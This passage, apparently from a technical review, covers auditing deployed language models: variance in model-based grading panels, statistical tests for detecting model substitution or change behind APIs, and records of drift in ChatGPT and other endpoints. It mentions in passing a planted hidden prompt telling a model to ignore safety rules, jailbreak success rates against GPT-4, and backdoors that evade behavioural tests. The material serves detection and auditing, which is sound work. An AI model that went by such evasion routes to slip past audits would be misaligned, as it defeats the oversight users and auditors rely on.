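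An auditor also cannot measure a grader's offset once and subtract it everywhere. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MindEval, where each output is a ten-turn session with a simulated therapy patient and scores run from 1 to 5. Gemini had graded every model above the panel's average on MT-Bench, but on MindEval it graded Llama 0.40 points below the average and Qwen 0.79 points below.

Rotation gives a poor grader the same weight as a good one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of nine systems, instead tested accepting a conclusion only if two graders from different providers both reached it. This requirement had no benefit when both graders aligned well with human votes. When one aligned poorly, the requirement removed that grader's wrong conclusions but left a conclusion for only 35% of the comparisons. This part of the study used three graders,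 so the size of that loss is weak evidence about other panels.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils learned beyond what their earlier results predicted. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the observers' ratings. Combining models often moved the ratings further from the value-added measures, even when Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models agreed.

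Weak alignment with learning gains is unsurprising, because value-added measures are noisy and a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom. Agreement between models did not improve that alignment, which is more worrying. In Hardy and Kim's breakdown of the rating error, the largest share, 24%, mixed repeat noise with disagreement specific to one combination of model, prompt, lesson and rubric item. Their lessons were fixed texts, so the study contains no output variance.

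### Three responses and three gradings

The Office benchmark tests products instead of models behind an API. Shaik and colleagues at Microsoft sent 120 professional questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to the public chat websites of GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts had split the reference answers into 5,414 claims. Three model graders each judged whether a response stated a given claim, and the majority verdict counted.

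The researchers collected three complete sets of responses from each product and ran the whole panel three times on each set. The standard deviations below are in percentage points.

| Product | Score | Between response sets | Between gradings of one set | Between response sets, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
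| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Shaik and colleagues report that the standard deviation across responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times that across gradings. The response figure still includes some grading noise, because each set's score is an average of three gradings and so retains a third of the grading variance. For GPT, subtracting that third gives a response variance of 0.45² − 0.15²/3 = 0.195, or a standard deviation of 0.44. The last column applies this correction to all three products, and the figures change little. In terms of variances, which add up, the corrected response figures are about 2.4 to 8.7 times the grading figures.

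Three sets of responses give only a rough estimate of how much responses vary. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for GPT's 0.45 runs from about 0.23 to 2.8. For Claude alone, the data do not rule out that grading noise contributes more variation than the responses do. If the ratio of response variance to grading variance is the same for all three products, pooling them puts the lower limit of that ratio at about 1.3. Under that assumption, it is fairly certain that response variance is larger than grading variance, but uncertain by how much.

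Some of the response variation may come from version drift, because collection ran from 2 April to 18 May 2026. Any effect on the overall scores was probably small, because they are close together.

Individual verdicts can change even when the total barely does, as happened with refusals at temperature 0. A standard deviation of 0.15 points is a net change of about eight claims out of 5,414.

### Why the two results fit together

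The two studies measure different kinds of grading variation. Shaik and colleagues reran the same three graders, which measures only the panel's repeat noise. Zhu and colleagues compared graders with each other, so their figure mostly reflects offsets between graders.

The graders in the Office benchmark also differ widely in leniency. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The gap of nearly 22 points between the most lenient and the strictest grader is over 100 times the standard deviation between repeated gradings. This gap does not appear in the variance analysis because all three graders vote every time.

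These graders differ almost entirely in strictness. Claude failed 36.5% of the claims, and Claude and Gemini both failed 36.5%, so Gemini failed almost everything Claude did, plus about another 22% of the claims. The graders behave like three pass marks on one scale, so the majority verdict is usually that of the middle grader, GPT-5.4. If Microsoft had replaced GPT-5.4 with a grader whose verdicts matched Claude's, the panel would have passed 63.5% of the claims. A grader that matched Gemini would have lowered that to 41.7%. Either panel might have been just as repeatable as the real one.

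Shaik and colleagues argue that the majority verdict can be treated as a stable measurement because of the low variation between repeated gradings and the agreement between graders. This holds for anyone who uses the same panel, but low variation between repeated gradings is no evidence that a different panel would give a similar score. Their advice to spend money on more responses before more regrading is sound, though it is not a reason to avoid adding different graders.

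The CyclicJudge data give a similar result under the Office benchmark's conditions. With the questions and the five graders fixed, the question and offset terms drop out of Qwen's variance, leaving 0.0033 from outputs and 0.0037 from the residual. The graders' share falls from about 98% to about half. Some of that half is disagreement over particular questions and outputs, which would also drop out if the same panel graded the same outputs again.

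When two auditors who share a grading panel get conflicting results, they should therefore look first at output variance and differences in set-up. If each auditor chose its own grader, the difference between graders could easily be larger than any difference caused by the chatbot's randomness.

### Other crossed studies

An offset matters less when an audit only ranks systems, provided the grader is equally lenient towards all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measures how far this holds. Its main data come from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine graders scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

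The damaging term is the interaction between system and grader, meaning that a grader favours some systems over others. With one grader, adding questions cannot raise the generalizability coefficient above

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × grader)]

On questions from MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 for the full panel of nine graders. Three of the nine, including one deliberately weak grader, were there to test extremes. With only the six current models as graders, the ceiling was 0.80, and on the other three sets of questions it was between 0.83 and 0.93, so a single good grader can rank systems quite reliably on some tests. On MT-Bench, replacing the generic rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data, without adding a grader.

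Asking graders which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, nearly removed the interaction and raised the ceiling to 0.99. It also introduced a new bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Pairwise comparison doesn't help a compliance audit much, because both answers may break the rule.

The study's repeat noise first came out as zero because the software that passed requests to the graders had stored their earlier responses and returned them for 99.8% of the repeats. An auditor who sees perfectly consistent regrading should check for stored responses before concluding that the grader is consistent.

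Most systems answered each question only once, so output variance cannot be separated from the tendency of different systems to do well on different questions. Only 12 systems answered one set of questions again under identical settings. New outputs alone rarely produced a false difference, doing so in 2.5% of comparisons between two sets of answers from the same system. The safety analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also cannot isolate output variance, because it treats each prompt and its single reply as one item.

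Some researchers vary outputs and graders in separate checks. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) repeated generation with five random seeds on a tenth of its benchmark and found little variation in average scores. In another check, scores from a second grading model reversed the order of two models. Because the checks were separate, they do not show whether the reversal would persist with new outputs.

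Human graders can disagree so much that an audit can't safely ignore either their disagreement or the model's randomness. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five experts rated answers to questions from patients with a high-risk papillomavirus infection. Two chatbots each generated the answers three times.

| Chatbot | First set | Second set | Third set |
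|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 Instant | 21.39 | 21.79 | 21.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.61 | 19.39 | 21.11 |

DeepSeek would have come out slightly ahead on the first set alone but 2.4 points behind on the second alone. The experts' ratings were also unreliable. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.13 and 0.22 across the five rated qualities, and averaging all five experts raised it only to between 0.42 and 0.59. One expert's scores would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether DeepSeek's second set was really worse. These low values do not prove that the experts were careless, because they can arise when the answers are all of similar quality.

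## Statistical tests for a changed model behind an API

Crossed designs separate output variance from grading variance only while the system stays the same. An auditor who gets different answers in May and July can't tell from the answers alone whether the system changed, because an unchanged chatbot also gives different answers. Turning sampling off does not help. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts with sampling off to several companies that host the same open models. None of the texts exactly matched the ones the researchers generated on their own computers, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as a change would have flagged every company.

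The auditor has to test whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, meaning that both sources produce each possible output with the same probability. One set comes from the system under test. The other is a reference, which may come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same system at an earlier date.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two distributions are the same. The test reduces the two sets of outputs to one number that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor flags a change if the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, usually 5%. This limit sets the rate of false alarms, which are flags raised when nothing has changed. Power is the probability of flagging a real change, and it depends on the size of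 the change and the number of outputs.

### A test worked by hand

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to pick blue, green or red, 50 times in May and 50 times in July.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| July | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Expected each month if nothing changed | 25 | 16 | 9 |

The expected count for each answer is the average of its counts in the two months. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the six observed counts. In each month blue contributes 25/25 = 1, green 4/16 = 0.25 and red 9/9 = 1, so the total is 4.5. With three possible answers, the p-value is about exp(−4.5/2), or 10.5%, and the auditor does not flag a change.

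With 100 answers a month in the same proportions, the statistic would be 9 and the p-value 1.1%, low enough to flag. If these are the chatbot's true proportions, the test would detect the change about 46% of the time with 50 answers a month and 77% of the time with 100.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* to audit relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly answer with a cheaper one. When asked to choose "at random", language models pick some options much more often than others, and this pattern differs between models. For each of 16 models, the researchers stored 1,000 answers from trusted sources to each of five multiple-choice prompts. Each audit then compared 50 new answers per prompt with the stored ones.

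The test combines the five p-values by averaging tan[π(0.5 − *p*)] over the prompts and converting the result back into a p-value. A single very small p-value dominates this average. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

With 250 requests, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for the four models examined most closely, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. This accuracy reflects the power to detect substitutes more than the false-alarm rate, because 15 of the 16 systems compared with each reference were substitutes. Even a false-alarm rate of 8% would be compatible with it. For some models, changing the system prompt or sampling settings also triggered a flag, although the model was the same.

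### Comparing whole texts

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting identical answers reveals little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measure how similar the texts are. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both texts have the same token. If *y* and *y*′ are reference texts, *z* and *z*′ are texts from the API and *k* is the number of matching positions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

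MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Suppose two texts from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but texts from different sources match at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The MMD is zero if the distributions are the same, though an estimate from a small sample will differ from zero by chance.

A permutation test estimates how large an MMD chance alone would produce. The auditor mixes the two sets of outputs, splits them again at random and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original one. Two auditors who used the same prompts, interface and settings could run this test on their stored outputs if they had several per prompt.

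In laboratory tests, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia passages ten times each. They then introduced changes such as watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that identify a provider's text) and quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Median power was 77.4% when comparing tokens. Many APIs return only plain text, which the auditor has to compare character by character, and power was often lower in that case, for example with Llama 3.1 8B.

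| What the API served instead | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B | 100% |
| A 4-bit version | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| A watermarked version | 32% |
| An 8-bit version | 7% |

With a false-alarm limit of 5%, a power of 7% means that the test hardly ever detected the 8-bit version.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. The endpoints came from nine companies selling access to four Llama models, and the researchers compared their output with that of the weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its output differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions, and only if at least five of ten repeated tests flagged it. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. The false-alarm limit was 1%, so chance alone would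 be expected to produce fewer than one failure. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

These failures do not show that the companies swapped the model. Perplexity's texts varied less than the reference texts, which could be due to a lower sampling temperature or to different weights. But on the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

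### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the API only once and uses ordinary questions from real users. The auditor needs the model's published weights to generate 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted computer.

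The auditor scores each answer by how unusual its wording is under the trusted model. At every position, the trusted model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. The auditor finds the percentile of the API's answer among the trusted model's 100 answers. If the API serves the same model, every percentile is equally likely. If it serves a model that often picks tokens the trusted model ranks low, the percentiles cluster near the top.

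The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far *n* percentiles are from an even spread. If *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1,

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Zhu, Ye and colleagues tested cases where the provider answers only some requests with the altered model. The figures below are statistical power averaged over shares of altered answers from 0% to 100%, with 100 API requests per test.

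| Planted change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden prompt to ignore safety rules | 86–89% | 75–82% |

Neither test detected the 8-bit version of Gemma, since flagging 5% of systems at random would also score 5%. Both were much better at detecting the hidden prompt, a change that matters more to a safety auditor. The comparison somewhat understates the MMD test's power, because the test had 100 API answers here instead of the 250 that Gao and colleagues used.

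The rank test also avoided a misleading flag. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time because Hugging Face's API omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's flag rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. Auditors should therefore check the texts that produced a flag before concluding that the model has changed.

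### Measuring the probabilities behind one token

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. For example, if the probability of one token falls from 60% to 59%, an auditor who can see only the chosen tokens needs tens of thousands of answers to detect the change reliably.

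In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Log-probabilities shift slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that text varies at temperature 0, so one comparison is not enough. The researchers collect several replies on each of two dates and average each token's log-probability for each date. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and they use a permutation test to get the p-value.

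They made 290 changes to five small open models, ranging from barely altered weights to severe damage. They compared methods by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Method | AUC | Cost of a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
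| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example conversation. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with any of the three detection methods.

The main obstacle to these tests is limited access. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. Access can also shrink. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests.

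Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers limited false alarms by flagging only jumps to at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, which made the monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test.

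The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at a steady rate, an endpoint has about a 13% chance of changing between two audits that are two months apart. The rate ranged by provider from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks. Some changes may have been trivial. In one case the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens.

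### Prompts with two tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which achieves similar sensitivity without log-probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, a prompt with a clear favourite gives the same first token even after a small change to the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding differences make both turn up in repeated requests. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time.

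The auditor first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to create a reference. For each later check, the auditor collects only three answers per prompt and compares the token proportions with the reference.

Three answers to one prompt would not be enough, because two evenly tied tokens will give three identical answers 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³) even if nothing has changed, and this looks like a broken tie. It will happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time, so averaging over the prompts makes a false alarm much less likely.

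B3IT detected planted changes with an AUC of 0.90, for $2.20 per year of hourly checks. Even when adapted to temperature 0, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

The researchers found at least one usable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, all serving fairly cheap models. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Any script that still used the old name would have been testing the new model.

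B3IT requires a temperature at or near 0, which developers can't count on setting for models such as Claude Fable 5.2. It also fails if the API hides the start of the model's output, as Amazon's did for two reasoning models. And because it needs a reference from the same endpoint, it can't detect a substitution that began before the auditor first queried it.

### Allowing for honest differences in settings

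A provider can serve the right model and still fail these tests because it uses a different temperature, adds a default system prompt or discourages repetition. Auditors can loosen the test to allow for such choices, but then a dishonest provider that substitutes a cheaper model on only some requests may pass. Even without loosening, the MMD test can miss partial substitution. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from an 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it flags an unchanged model.

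Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use the fact that settings shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out. Their method requires the weights of the claimed model. For each token in an answer, the auditor calculates its surprisal *s*, the negative logarithm of its probability under that model. If *H* is the average surprisal of the model's own choices at that point and σ² is their variance, the score for the answer is

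*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

A score near 0 is typical of the claimed model, and a large positive score means the answer contains tokens that model would rarely choose. The auditor recalculates the scores at many temperatures and keeps the temperature at which they add up to about zero. This removes most of the shift in scores caused by legitimate settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

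To set a limit on such answers, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that an honest provider would exceed at most 5% of the time, and used the highest count as the limit. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

They checked the false-alarm rate on 26 endpoints that appeared honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test. No endpoint failed more than 6.9% of its audits. Without the configuration settings that discourage repetition, 26.9% of audits of the model developer's own endpoint would have raised a false alarm.

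To measure power, they mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
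| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model, the previous release of the one under audit, served by different companies. Whether the test detects a substitute can therefore depend on how the provider serves it. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the power at 10% from 69% to 93% for one provider's version but left it at zero for the developer's.

Under the same calibration, the MMD and rank tests had no power to detect a 10% substitution in short answers. Neither test can adjust for temperature, so a threshold loose enough to accept every setting an honest provider might use also accepts a 10% substitution. Both tests would perform better if the auditor knew the provider's settings.

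An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. The test can also flag changes other than a substituted model. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

### Testing for a change in the audited behaviour

A change to the model may not affect what the auditor is measuring. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Similarly, one step of fine-tuning can change a model's log-probabilities without making it break a rule more often.

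*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a chosen behaviour has changed by more than a set tolerance, ε. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each output from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. The distributions can differ even if their averages match, as when a model produces both more harmless answers and more extremely toxic ones.

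The test also addresses the false alarms that accumulate in any regular monitoring. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, an auditor who runs an ordinary test every day has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days if the results are independent, and would expect about 18 in a year. Auditors can divide the limit by the number of planned tests, but this lowers each test's power.

Richter and colleagues instead treat the evidence as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the two versions behave differently. A small neural network learns from earlier scores which values φ to assign so as to tell the versions apart. If *b* and *b*′ are the old and new versions' scores on the next prompt, the auditor's money is multiplied by

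[1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] / exp(ε)

If the behaviour has stayed within the tolerance, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore keep adding prompts and flag a change as soon as the money reaches 20 units. The 5% limit applies to each system separately, so an auditor who monitors 50 unchanged systems could still get two or three false alarms.

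In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

They also trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code, and its average toxicity rose. When they set the tolerance to the shift caused by a change in sampling settings alone, the test flagged all five versions. As they raised the tolerance towards the true size of each shift, the test flagged fewer. The auditor should therefore set the tolerance before testing, based on how large a change would matter under the standard.

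The method needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and some behaviours, such as deception, are hard to score at all. The same version of the grader should score the old and new outputs, to rule out grader drift.

Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. A test for any change may do better, since training that adds a backdoor usually alters the model's other outputs slightly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. Regular behavioural audits are still needed even when the cheap test finds no change, because a new instruction that only shortens long answers, for instance, might leave the first token unchanged.

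### What a flag or a clean result supports

These tests can detect a difference in outputs but not its cause. Cai and colleagues note that MMD distances can be quite large even between copies of the same model, because providers use different software to run it. For a user, a change in serving software may matter as much as a change in the weights. When two audits disagree, either change counts as version drift if it happened between the audits. If the auditors used different providers at the same time, a difference in software or weights counts as a set-up difference.

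The choice of reference also limits what an auditor can conclude. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so they can only compare it with its own earlier outputs or with the company's official API. An auditor who expects to repeat an audit should therefore save many answers to each prompt the first time, along with log-probabilities if possible, to use as a reference.

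When a test finds no change, the auditor can rule out only changes that the test would probably have detected. The auditor can estimate the test's power by planting a change in stored data, for example by replacing 10% of the outputs with those of a related model and counting how often the test flags the mixture. The auditor could then report "no change detected, with 90% power to detect a change in which 10% of outputs came from the previous release", but not "the model did not change". That result applies only to the prompts, account and dates of the test.

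These estimates assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognised audit requests could handle them differently. Ordinary-looking prompts make audit requests harder to recognise, but not impossible. Zhu, Ye and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

Auditors need the provider's help to get stronger assurance. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware, can certify which software and weights produced an answer. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced about 3% fewer tokens per second.

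## Records of deployed systems that changed over time

Statistical tests can't show why a system changed, but researchers or providers have published details of what changed and when for a few deployed systems. Some apparent changes came from the test questions or the scoring, and some real changes went undiagnosed for weeks.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

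Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite". When they repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and only the usual guess had changed.

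Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, which agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. The March score of 84.0% seems to contradict them, since a model that always guesses "prime" would score 50%.

The two teams' choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. A program that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84% on their test, so the March version's score is not evidence that it did more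 than check the last digit, though it may have.

The dispute over programming was about scoring. Chen and colleagues submitted each response unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests, and counted the ones it accepted. The June version of GPT-4 usually put formatting marks around its code, which made the website reject it. For the revised paper, they scored the same stored responses a second way.

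| Scoring rule | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the response unedited | 52% | 10% |
| Remove the text around the code first | 52% | 70% |

Scoring the same outputs under a different rule turned a 42-point fall into an 18-point rise. The test had only 50 problems, so the rise could be chance, but the fall is too large for that. Which rule is right depends on the standard. The prompt had asked for code only, and most of GPT-4's responses would no longer have worked for a company whose software ran them directly.

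Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper later training changes regularly. They found no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had declined. James Zou, a co-author of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, told Scientific American that it was hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Most compliance audits are about behaviour, though, and some of GPT-4's behaviour clearly changed. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known prompt designed to defeat its safety training, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June.

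The comparison that best separates change from randomness used 1,506 opinion poll questions. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of them differently from the March version. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

The March and June versions were separate snapshots that developers could choose between, so none of this shows that OpenAI changed a model secretly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) still describes the fall from 52% to 10% as happening "without any version change".

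### Longer monitoring

Better evidence of unannounced changes comes from repeated tests of the same model name. Chauvin and colleagues checked log-probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. Their results suggest that the risk depends on who hosts the model. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure each had about 0.27 suspected changes per year, compared with about 1.1 for those from the other seven providers. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, so publishing weights does not guarantee a stable service. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes.

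The monitors found no change on OpenAI's endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint whose behaviour reversed between August and October 2025 was named "gpt-5-chat-latest". A provider can point a name like that at a new version because it hasn't promised to keep the version fixed. The two results are compatible if endpoints with dated names are more stable than those with "latest" names, but one reversal is weak evidence for a general rule.

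Monitoring an API can also miss changes to a product. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. Full benchmarks could detect such changes if run often enough on the product, but the cost discourages it. The DailyBench project tested five models through APIs four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

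In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed five studies of behavioural change in deployed or released models, including those by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues. None included an estimate of the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and its spread over repeated tests shows how large a difference can arise by chance. The reruns of GPT-3.5 were the closest thing to a null test that Kaplan found in this literature.

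### Attempts to repeat published studies

If deployed models change, published results about them should be hard to reproduce. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to provide complete code and data, and the researchers could run the experiments from only five of those 18. They repeated each experiment 15 or 30 times and could reproduce two of the five studies in part and none in full.

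The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but in 15 new runs the success rate never exceeded 56%. The repeated runs showed that output variance could not plausibly account for the difference, but not whether the model or the set-up was responsible. The original paper did not specify the GPT-4 version, so Angermeir and colleagues chose one, and also had to build their own environment for running the translated programs.

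The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of hidden changes to the models. Among the 18 papers, missing files and software conflicts were the most common obstacles, each affecting six. Five papers depended at least partly on models that OpenAI had retired.

Model retirement is a growing problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. For 42% of these mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

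Models on free or fast-changing services can disappear sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in its study were gone within about three months. The stored outputs survived, so other people could regrade them, but nobody could generate new outputs from the missing models.

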